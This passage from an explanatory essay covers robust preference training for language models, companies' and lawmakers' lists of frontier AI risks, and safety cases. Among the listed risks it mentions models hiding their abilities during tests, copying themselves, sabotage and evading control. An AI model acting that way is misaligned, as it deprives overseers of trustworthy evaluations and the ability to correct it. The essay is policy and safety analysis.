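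4. During training, it keeps finding the group with the lowest average score and updates the chatbot to suit that group.

In a small test on film reviews, 80 percent of the simulated preferences favoured positive text and 20 percent favoured short text. A single reward model led to positive but long text, while the worst-case method produced text that was both positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can satisfy both.

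In a larger test, GPT-4 played people who disagreed about how expert, long or friendly an answer should be. The table shows how often, in percent, each trained model beat its starting model for each side of each disagreement.

| Disagreement | One reward model, 10:1 mix | One reward model, even mix | Worst-off group protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 55.1 and 45.1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 57.5 and 60.0 |
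| Length | 54.0 and 46.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 |
| Friendliness | 56.0 and 45.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

With ten people on one side for each person on the other, ordinary training left the smaller side worse off than before. Protecting the worst-off group helped both sides without lowering the average. But the worst-case method learned from equal numbers on each side, so the even mix is the fairer comparison, and its gains there are mostly 1 to 3 points on a test with 50 prompts. The sorting step put everyone in the right group after four rounds, but this was an easy test because the researchers had created exactly two groups and told the method to look for two.

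### National majorities as groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do the same with DPO:

min over π of [ max over groups *g* of ( average DPO loss on comparisons from *g* ) ]

This is group DRO applied to comparisons, except that the prompt also identifies the group, so the model can learn to answer each group differently.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the loss of the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that trades one against the other but leave open how to choose it. They also report no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

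To turn the survey into comparisons, the researchers counted each country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. An option counts as Nigeria's preference whether 51 or 99 percent of Nigerians chose it. The experiment protects national majorities but has no group for people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

### What makes a group the worst off

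Finding the worst-off group requires a common scale, and preference comparisons don't supply one, so somebody has to decide where each group's zero lies. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. If a developer adds 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices, but that group will probably never again count as the worst off.

The DPO loss avoids this difficulty, but training may then concentrate on the group with the most internal disagreement, even if no model could serve that group better. A group that splits evenly on every question has an average loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the model does, while a unanimous group's loss can fall almost to zero.

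### Protecting against any nearby preferences

Most collections of comparisons don't record who made them. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore draw a ball of radius ρ around the whole dataset and solve

min over θ of [ max over distributions *P* within ρ of the data of ( average DPO loss under *P* ) ]

They measure the distance by Wasserstein distance or by relative entropy. In practice, the Wasserstein version adds a penalty that is large when small changes to the data would change the loss a lot. The relative-entropy version multiplies the weight of each comparison by

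e^((loss − average loss) / τ)

where a smaller τ means more caution. With τ at 0.5, a comparison whose loss is 1 above the average gets about 7.4 times the weight of an average one.

Reweighting doesn't require anyone to name a group, but like other methods that don't use group labels, it can give a labeller's mistake as much weight as a minority's sincere choice. It also can't supply missing opinions, such as those of people over 60 if the company hired no labellers of that age.

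In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that gave 90 percent weight to text expressing fear and 10 percent to anger, then tested them on other mixtures. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight moved toward anger, while both robust versions held steady.

Another experiment tested a model with eight billion parameters on standard benchmarks. The relative-entropy version raised the model's score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered its score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. Software generated the preferences in all these tests, so the results don't show whether the ball covers the ways real groups of people differ.

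*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to make worst-case training less pessimistic by minimizing regret. If labellers rarely saw a certain kind of answer, its score may be badly wrong, and worst-case training discourages a model from giving it. The regret version compares the model only with alternative models that would be best under some plausible set of scores. If all those alternatives also give the rare answer, uncertainty about its score no longer counts against the model. The developer still decides which scores are plausible.

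### Four blocs and two policies

When a method uses groups, the way it divides people can be enough to determine the result. For example, a population might have four equally large blocs, with two possible policies for a chatbot. The invented numbers show how satisfied each bloc is on a common scale.

| Bloc | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern young | 7.5 | 8 |
| Northern old | 6.5 | 4 |
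| Southern young | 5.5 | 8 |
| Southern old | 4.5 | 4 |

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can divide these people in several ways.

| Grouping | Worst-off average, policy 1 | Worst-off average, policy 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By region | 5 | 6 | Policy 2 |
| By age | 5.5 | 4 | Policy 1 |
| All four blocs | 4.5 | 4 | Policy 1 |
| Everyone together | 6 | 6 | Tie |

Grouping by region favours policy 2 because each region's average hides the dissatisfaction of its older people, which grouping by age reveals. Only the grouping differs between the rows, so a manager who already wanted policy 2 could get it by reporting results by region.

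Sorting people by their choices still lets whoever writes the prompts influence the groups. If the comparisons concern only these two policies, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues will separate young from old, since both young blocs prefer policy 2 and both old blocs prefer policy 1. If most of the comparisons concern local news or dialect, it may well separate north from south.

Minimizing the largest regret gives a tie in every row because both policies have the same overall average. With two policies and two equal groups, this rule always ranks the policies the same way the average does.

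The four-bloc row isn't a neutral choice, because older people in the south also differ among themselves. The blocs could be divided further, down to single people, but each person would have too few comparisons to measure their preferences.

### The worst-off or the average

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their objective by an egalitarian rule they take from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, to maximize the lowest utility of any *individual*. But their method averages within groups, which makes the four-bloc result depend on the grouping.

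The best-known case for putting the worst-off first comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He argues that they would have no sound basis for estimating their chances and might end up in a position they couldn't accept. They would therefore secure equal basic liberties first, then allow inequalities in wealth and power only if these benefit the least advantaged.

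Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions and goods such as income, so the argument doesn't apply directly to satisfaction with a chatbot. He also had to define the least advantaged. He suggested people in the position of unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median income, and accepted that some arbitrariness was unavoidable.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to reach a different conclusion, that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should want the highest average utility. In 1955 he also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on imagining oneself as someone else. It assumes that each individual and society as a whole follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by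 a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The drug would save the first patient's life and give the second a few more months. A rule that puts the worst-off first would give the drug to the patient with cancer, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong.

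For chatbots, the worry is that a small group could gain something close to a veto. If 99 percent of users rate one policy at 8 and another at 5, while the remaining 1 percent rate them at 4 and 4.1, protecting the worst-off group means choosing the second policy. For every person who gains a tenth of a point, 99 people lose 3 points each. The rule also rewards groups for exaggerating their dissatisfaction. Sen, too, pointed out that it ignores how many people lose.

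Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that optimizing for the average permits the opposite abuse, in which a trivial gain for the majority outweighs a serious harm to a few. This answer is strong when the harm is serious, as when a model gives dangerous advice to people in distress, but much weaker when the groups disagree about the length or tone of responses.

The average doesn't depend on how a developer divides the population, as the tie in the four-bloc example shows, but it does depend on whom the developer asks. If the developer hires twice as many northern labellers as southern ones, policy 1 averages 6.33 and policy 2 still averages 6.

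### Representation without labels

In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that AI developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Some social choice methods protect minority groups without specifying which groups those are.

One such idea, from committee elections, is that if a committee has *k* seats and at least one *k*th of the voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of those voters should get a representative they approve of. This covers every large enough group that agrees on something, even if nobody has named the group. Sara Fish and colleagues applied a version of this idea in 2023, using a language model to write a short list of statements to represent the range of opinion in a population.

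With two seats in the four-bloc example, the company would offer both policies. The two young blocs make up half the population and agree on policy 2, while the two old blocs agree on policy 1. Every bloc would get the policy it prefers without anyone having to record age or region.

Daniel Halpern and colleagues proposed a similar approach to reward models in 2025. They train a collection of reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 30 percent of people prefer short answers, about 30 percent of the reward models should score short answers higher. The method doesn't need group labels or a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

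The developer still decides how many models to offer and whose comparisons to collect. The set of answers also matters, because adding near-copies of an answer can distort the scores that standard training produces. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed this in 2025 and proposed a reweighting to prevent it.

Offering several models also works only where people can each use a different one. A company can let each user choose a tone, but it needs one rule on whether to help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk aren't the ones choosing the model.

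### What the data can say about the radius

If the uncertainty set is a ball around the data, the developer has to choose its radius, and a larger radius has a statistical drawback. Xu and colleagues could prove only that the error in their models' parameters shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), where *n* is the number of comparisons, while for ordinary DPO the rate is *n*^(−1/2). Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons at the rate they proved, compared with 4 times as many at the ordinary DPO rate.

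Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, examine this tradeoff for a related method, which trains a model to match *how much* better one answer is than another. They prove that no fixed radius can both have a real chance of containing the true distribution and guarantee the faster rate in every case. If the developer requires the ball to contain the true distribution, the guaranteed rate drops to *n*^(−1/4). If the radius shrinks quickly enough to restore the faster rate, the ball eventually excludes the true distribution. A ball wide enough to contain the true distribution also contains others, and guarding against those moves the model's settings away from the ones that suit the true distribution.

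Sahu and Wells also prove that their method can achieve the faster rate with Wasserstein and relative-entropy balls. The two results are consistent because they concern different errors. The faster rate is how quickly the trained model approaches the best robust model for a given ball, whether or not that ball contains the truth.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) gives a result that looks more optimistic, for a broad range of problems outside preference training. The radius of its uncertainty set shrinks at about *n*^(−1/2), yet the set still contains the true distribution with high probability and adds no more than about *n*^(−1/2) to the loss. This need not contradict Sahu and Wells, who measure error in the settings rather than in the loss. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the excess loss grows with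 the square of the error in the settings, so an excess of *n*^(−1/2) allows an error of *n*^(−1/4). A developer who cares only about performance may therefore lose less of it by requiring coverage than the slower rate suggests.

Robustness seems to help in practice. Sahu and Wells trained an eight-billion-parameter model on preferences from a reward model, then tested it on separate human comparisons from Anthropic. Training moved the model toward the answer people preferred in 72.9 percent of pairs with DPO, 75.0 percent with the non-robust version of their method, and 78.0 percent with the robust version using a chi-squared ball.

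For data from several groups, they test a chi-squared radius equal to a standard statistical threshold divided by *n*. With six groups and 95 percent confidence, the threshold is 11.07, so 10,000 comparisons give a radius of about 0.0011. A group that supplied 10 percent of the comparisons could make up at most about 11 percent of any population in the ball. Like the radius for the chatbot company's request records, this radius allows for an unlucky sample but not for a change in the population, such as a doubling of the share of retired users.

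### Separate radii for three kinds of shift

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split the uncertainty set into three levels. The shares of the groups can change, the prompts within each group can change, and so can the preferences of people within a group who see the same two answers. Each level has its own radius, and the objective is

min over θ of [ max over group shares *w* of ( sum over groups *g* of *w*(*g*) × worst average loss within *g* ) ]

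The radius for group shares limits the veto problem. If shares can move by at most 10 percentage points in total, a group with 1 percent of the data can receive at most 11 percent of the weight. In the example with ratings of 8 and 5, the majority's policy then wins easily.

For prompts, the method uses adversarial training on the network's numerical representation of each prompt. For preferences, an adversary may reverse a share ρ of the choices. Jian and Yang show that this changes the loss on a comparison with margin *m* to

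log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + ρ × max(*m*, 0)

If no reversals are allowed, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the model toward the preferred answer. When ρ is between 0 and 1/2, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.9 when ρ is 0.05 and 1.4 when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero, so the comparison does not move the model away from the reference model. A developer who is cautious enough about changing preferences therefore relies on the reference model's existing behavior.

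The experiments used two small models and a collection of short texts expressing emotions. The table shows how accurate one of the models, which has half a billion parameters, was on its worst group.

| Training | No shift | Group shares shift | All three levels shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Wasserstein ball around all the data | 84.1 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
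| Prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| All three levels | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

Protection at all three levels did best in each column and had the highest average accuracy. But when only the group shares changed, guarding against changed prompts helped the worst group far more than guarding against changed group shares did. The gains may therefore come largely from more careful training in general, and less from matching each radius to the right kind of shift. The Wasserstein ball did well here, but on the other model it was mostly worse than ordinary DPO.

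The six groups were clusters of texts with similar content, sorted by an algorithm, rather than groups of people. A developer has up to 13 radii to choose, with one for prompts and one for preferences in each group, plus one for the group shares. The proven error bound also depends on the smallest group and shrinks only as its size to the power −1/4. The bound is about three times as large when that group has 100 comparisons as when it has 10,000, so dividing people more finely weakens the guarantee.

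Neither the radius trade-off nor the three levels determine which shifts deserve protection. Sahu and Wells show what a developer gives up to cover the population that supplied the data. Jian and Yang let a developer guard against a change in who uses the model without assuming that people have also changed their minds, which a single radius can't do. To set the radius for group shares, the company in the four-bloc example would still have to choose between age and region, then judge how many more older or southern users it should be ready to serve.

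## 2025 onward: companies and lawmakers fix the list of risks

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published frameworks that list the capabilities they fear most, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. The companies promise to test for these risks before every major launch. The uncertainty set is the list of risks, so a model that could do great damage in some unlisted way can pass every test in the framework.

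Lawmakers now have lists of risks too. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### Five lists

OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but the older framework remains the foundation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been at version 3.1 since April 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026.

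The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mandatory for the largest developers.

| List | Named risks | Test for a place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible |
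| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | A foreseeable path from the capability to severe harm |
| Anthropic (as of version 3.0) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by a model; automated research | A judgement that the capability could lead to a catastrophe |
| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Comes from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale |
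| California | Expert help with such weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | Could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in one incident |

The lists look alike, but their thresholds for harm differ considerably. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model acting alone stole $5 billion in a single fraud, the theft would meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

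Or suppose chatbots sway a few percent of voters in one election after another. The EU code covers this risk by name, but California's definition doesn't cover it, because there is no single incident and nobody dies or loses property. OpenAI's test probably excludes it too, since the harm builds slowly and voters can change their minds again.

OpenAI's test is also strict because a risk has to meet all five criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out. If a panel judges each criterion correctly 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will list a risk that meets all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The same strictness keeps out many risks that don't belong on the list, so whether it is a fault depends on whether leaving out a risk that belongs does more harm than including one that doesn't.

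### Who may change a list, and who must look beyond it

| List | Who can change it | Search for other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | The company assesses other capabilities, drawing on its own research and outside experts |
| Google DeepMind | The company, which reviews the framework at least once a year | A review may lead to new categories |
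| Anthropic | The board, after consulting a trust that elects some of its members | The company publishes risk reports, and outside experts review some of them |
| EU code | The EU's AI Office, by leading a revision of the code | Developers who sign must look for further risks |
| California | The state legislature | No duty beyond the risks in the act's definition |

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The review doesn't include the definition of a catastrophic risk, so it could extend the act to more companies without expanding the list of harms.

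The EU code has the clearest duty to search. For each model, a developer that has signed it must do the following:

1. It compiles a list of risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. It analyses each one, including how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. It decides which of them are systemic in the sense of the AI Act, and assesses those together with the four named risks.

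The code's examples of risks a developer might find include harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. A developer following these steps would at least have had a chance to consider sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update. But the developer does the search itself, and each risk it finds means more work before launch. A regulator can check that the developer followed the steps and wrote down its reasons much more easily than it can check whether an honest search would have found more risks.

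In the first version of its framework, from 2023, OpenAI voluntarily made a similar promise to keep looking for categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The current version describes a more general assessment, and puts some risks that don't meet the five criteria into "Research Categories", which the company studies without tying them to launch decisions. These risks include a model hiding its abilities during tests and a model copying itself.

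### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

That first version tracked four categories, including persuasion. A model reached the medium level if its writing persuaded people about as well as a typical news article. At the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place.

In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o just inside the medium risk level for persuasion and low in the other three categories. The model's writing on political topics was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. In February 2025, the company kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its developer interface while it reconsidered how to handle persuasion.

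Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and didn't make it a research category either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of people who misuse its products.

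This was a decision about where the work belonged, and OpenAI cited no new finding that models persuade poorly. It had been measuring persuasion for more than a year, so measurability was hardly the obstacle. Persuasion more likely failed the requirements that harm be severe, meaning thousands of deaths, and that it be immediate or irreversible. Both requirements are defensible, because a framework for catastrophes needs a limit, and people resist propaganda or recover from it in ways they can't with a plague.

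The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the press, objected that the danger depends on context and may be much greater for children or people in authoritarian states.

Nobody has produced direct evidence for the revenue explanation. A stronger criticism concerns what the replacements can do.

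A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers may do, and investigators catch an influence operation after it has begun. The company can't learn from either, before launch, whether its next model is much more persuasive than the last.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

On September 22, 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The company told Axios it had developed new tests for this.

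It described one approach in more detail the following spring. Researchers record volunteers' opinions, then randomly assign each volunteer to one of three groups. The first group gets no AI, the second talks to a model that has a goal but no explicit instruction to manipulate, and the third talks to a model that has been told to manipulate. The researchers then measure opinions again and observe what people do, to learn how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory".

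The two companies had access to much the same science. The first version of the largest study came out in July 2025, between their decisions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Around 40 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

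These results could support either company, so the companies' criteria seem to have mattered more than the evidence. The results show that researchers can measure persuasion and that developers can increase it, which favours listing it as a risk. But much of the effect fades, and the study concerns opinions rather than deaths, so it wouldn't be enough for persuasion to meet OpenAI's test.

The law may also have influenced the new threshold. The EU published its code, which lists harmful manipulation among its four named risks, in July 2025, and Google signed it that summer. Google DeepMind attributed the threshold to its own research, so the timing is only suggestive. OpenAI signed the code too, so it agreed to assess, for European purposes, a risk that its own framework had just dropped.

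Google DeepMind's category is narrower than its name suggests. It applies in "identified" contexts, which someone has to identify, and the framework places it under misuse. The category may not apply if a chatbot flatters a lonely user into a bad decision without anyone intending it.

### The case for a short list

A short list lets a company decide in advance which results should alarm it. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Without an existing threshold, staff would have had to argue, as a launch approached, about whether the results were bad enough to matter.

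Listing a risk doesn't guarantee a good response to it. When the framework came out, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified what it would do at the critical level. Cyberattacks were also the only category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

Shared categories make companies easier to compare. All five lists include biological and chemical weapons, so a reader can ask each developer how its latest model did. The comparison is less reliable when each company sets its own threshold, since "high" at one may be "moderate" at another.

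Courts also need definite terms. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to follow its own published framework. It would be far harder to prove that a company had failed to prevent "serious harm" in general. The EU code suggests that rules can still require a search for other risks, because a regulator can strictly enforce the rules on the four named risks and treat the search as a duty to follow a procedure.

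### The case against letting the author keep the pen

A company's competitors affect what it is willing to promise when it writes its own list. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise much. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

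Both changes concern safeguards, so they don't prove that competition shortens lists. But competition creates the same incentive to drop a category, since that takes less work than meeting its requirements. Companies can also revise their policies quickly. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months, and readers have to compare versions to find out whether a company has quietly dropped a risk. California helps a little by requiring large developers to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

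Google DeepMind used the same freedom to add a risk, probably sooner than a legislature would have, and defenders of company control can fairly cite that speed. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to anyone else. Other outside reviewers have found gaps in the framework's categories.

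A company may test for risks it hasn't listed, so the second objection, that nobody does, is too strong. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company tested its models for them and published the results. Anthropic had also written in 2024 that it took highly persuasive AI seriously but didn't understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. But no test result for an unlisted risk obliges the company to act. If a result is worrying and the launch is already late, staff have to persuade the company to act, whereas the framework would have settled the question for a listed risk.

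### What the White House's auditors may examine

Outside auditors might be able to correct a list that a company has drawn too narrowly. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

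1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
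4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The auditor therefore starts from controls the company has already chosen. If the company has no control for manipulation, the auditor has none to assess. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Under that description, a model designed to be extremely persuasive could pass because it was extremely persuasive.

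The White House used broader language in December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company promised to have its own safety team and an outside auditor in place by December 31 "to monitor model safety". Model safety could include almost anything, but a phrase in a press statement doesn't give an auditor the right to demand evidence about a risk the company hasn't listed.

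The published terms neither authorize nor forbid auditors to widen the list on their own. The word "including" leaves companies free to monitor other risks, and an auditor who notices a missing one could raise it with the board committee. It is unclear whether the committee must treat a missing category as a problem to fix. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gives the companies another chance to add risks.

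By the same December 31 deadline, each company must announce a roadmap for its technical controls, and minimum internal standards for them are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would start after the roadmap was public and have a month to influence the standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

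Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. If an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and finds little wrong, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the warning is sound. Every report should state which risks the auditor did not examine, which is one of the proposed remedies and would cost very little.

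## 2025 onward: can a safety case show that its list of hazards is complete?

An auditor can check whether a company's controls work without learning whether they cover the right dangers. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, operators often have to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced these arguments, called safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI researchers took up the idea in earnest around 2024.

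A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning for why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. The writer starts from a top claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough to release", and divides it into claims small enough to check.

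### From "every identified hazard" to "safe"

Suppose the chatbot company has adopted policy Q and considers any loss up to 5 acceptable. Its safety case might go like this:

1. In ordinary use, the loss is at most 2.
2. In crude misuse, the loss is at most 4.
3. In misuse in another language, the loss is at most 5.
4. Every identified hazard is therefore acceptable.
5. The chatbot is therefore safe enough to release.

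Lines 1 to 4 are true, but line 5 is false because an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces causes a loss of 10. Line 5 follows only if the company adds the claim that nothing missing from the list can cause a loss above 5. Every worst-case guarantee depends on such a completeness claim, since it holds only if the case that occurs is in the uncertainty set. In a safety case, the claim at least has its own line, where a reader can dispute it.

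In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend writing down such a side-claim wherever an argument divides a claim into parts. They also show that small doubts compound quickly. If the top claim needs every part to be true and the parts are independent, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each part, so a fragment with seven parts needs 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall.

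The completeness claim also limits how much confidence this argument can support. If the company is certain of lines 1 to 3 but only 80 percent sure that its list is complete, the argument can't support more than 80 percent confidence in line 5, even with further tests of the three listed hazards.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. The company's third line, about misuse in other languages, could face three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a conversation in Korean that caused a loss of 7. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as badly translated test prompts. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim, such as the company having tested only ten of the thousands of languages people speak.

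Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0, which has three stages:

1. The developer builds the positive case, in which each step follows logically from the claims and side-claims below it.
2. Critics look for defeaters. The developer answers each one, changes the system or changes the argument. Until that happens, the step in question and everything above it count as unsupported.
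3. The developer records any minor doubts that remain, and somebody decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A single credible hazard missing from the list refutes the claim that it is complete, while a search that finds none makes the claim only somewhat more likely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues include several prompts for such searches in their checklist of defeaters. In one, they ask whether the writers have considered risks beyond those that come to mind first, and suggest including at least one that nobody is discussing in the literature.

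### Nimrod: a hazard on the list

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had "missed the key dangers".

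But the list included the fire hazard. It was H73, a possible fire around a duct, according to the inquiry's criticisms of BAE Systems, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, the company still gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work.

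BAE Systems therefore largely decided which dangers received a proper analysis, and it had a contract to complete. The ministry, its customer, was under pressure to save money, and a news report copied in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* describes the ministry as sacrificing safety to cut costs. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the ministry accepted the safety case with little challenge.

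The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, so money doesn't explain everything. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that have little reason to look for hazards. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. Even if that is right, the company had not shown that H73 was acceptable.

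### Fukushima: a hazard with too small a radius

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a *design basis*, a set of extreme events that its engineers planned for, including a tsunami. When the operator, TEPCO, obtained its licence in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami height of 3.1 meters, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile that had reached a nearby port. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 meters, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The tsunami of March 11, 2011 reached roughly 14 to 15 meters. It flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

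TEPCO had already calculated a similar height in 2008, when its engineers estimated a wave of up to 15.7 meters based on a government panel's view that a large earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. Management asked the engineering society to study the question further and built no higher defences in the meantime.

The Japanese parliament's independent commission reported in 2012 that power companies had been improperly involved in setting the society's method, and that the regulator had adopted it without checking its validity. The commission also described the incentives to avoid stricter rules, which could have interrupted the plant's operation and weakened TEPCO's position in lawsuits. Japanese courts nevertheless acquitted TEPCO's executives of criminal negligence, because they doubted that the 2008 estimate was reliable enough to have required a shutdown.

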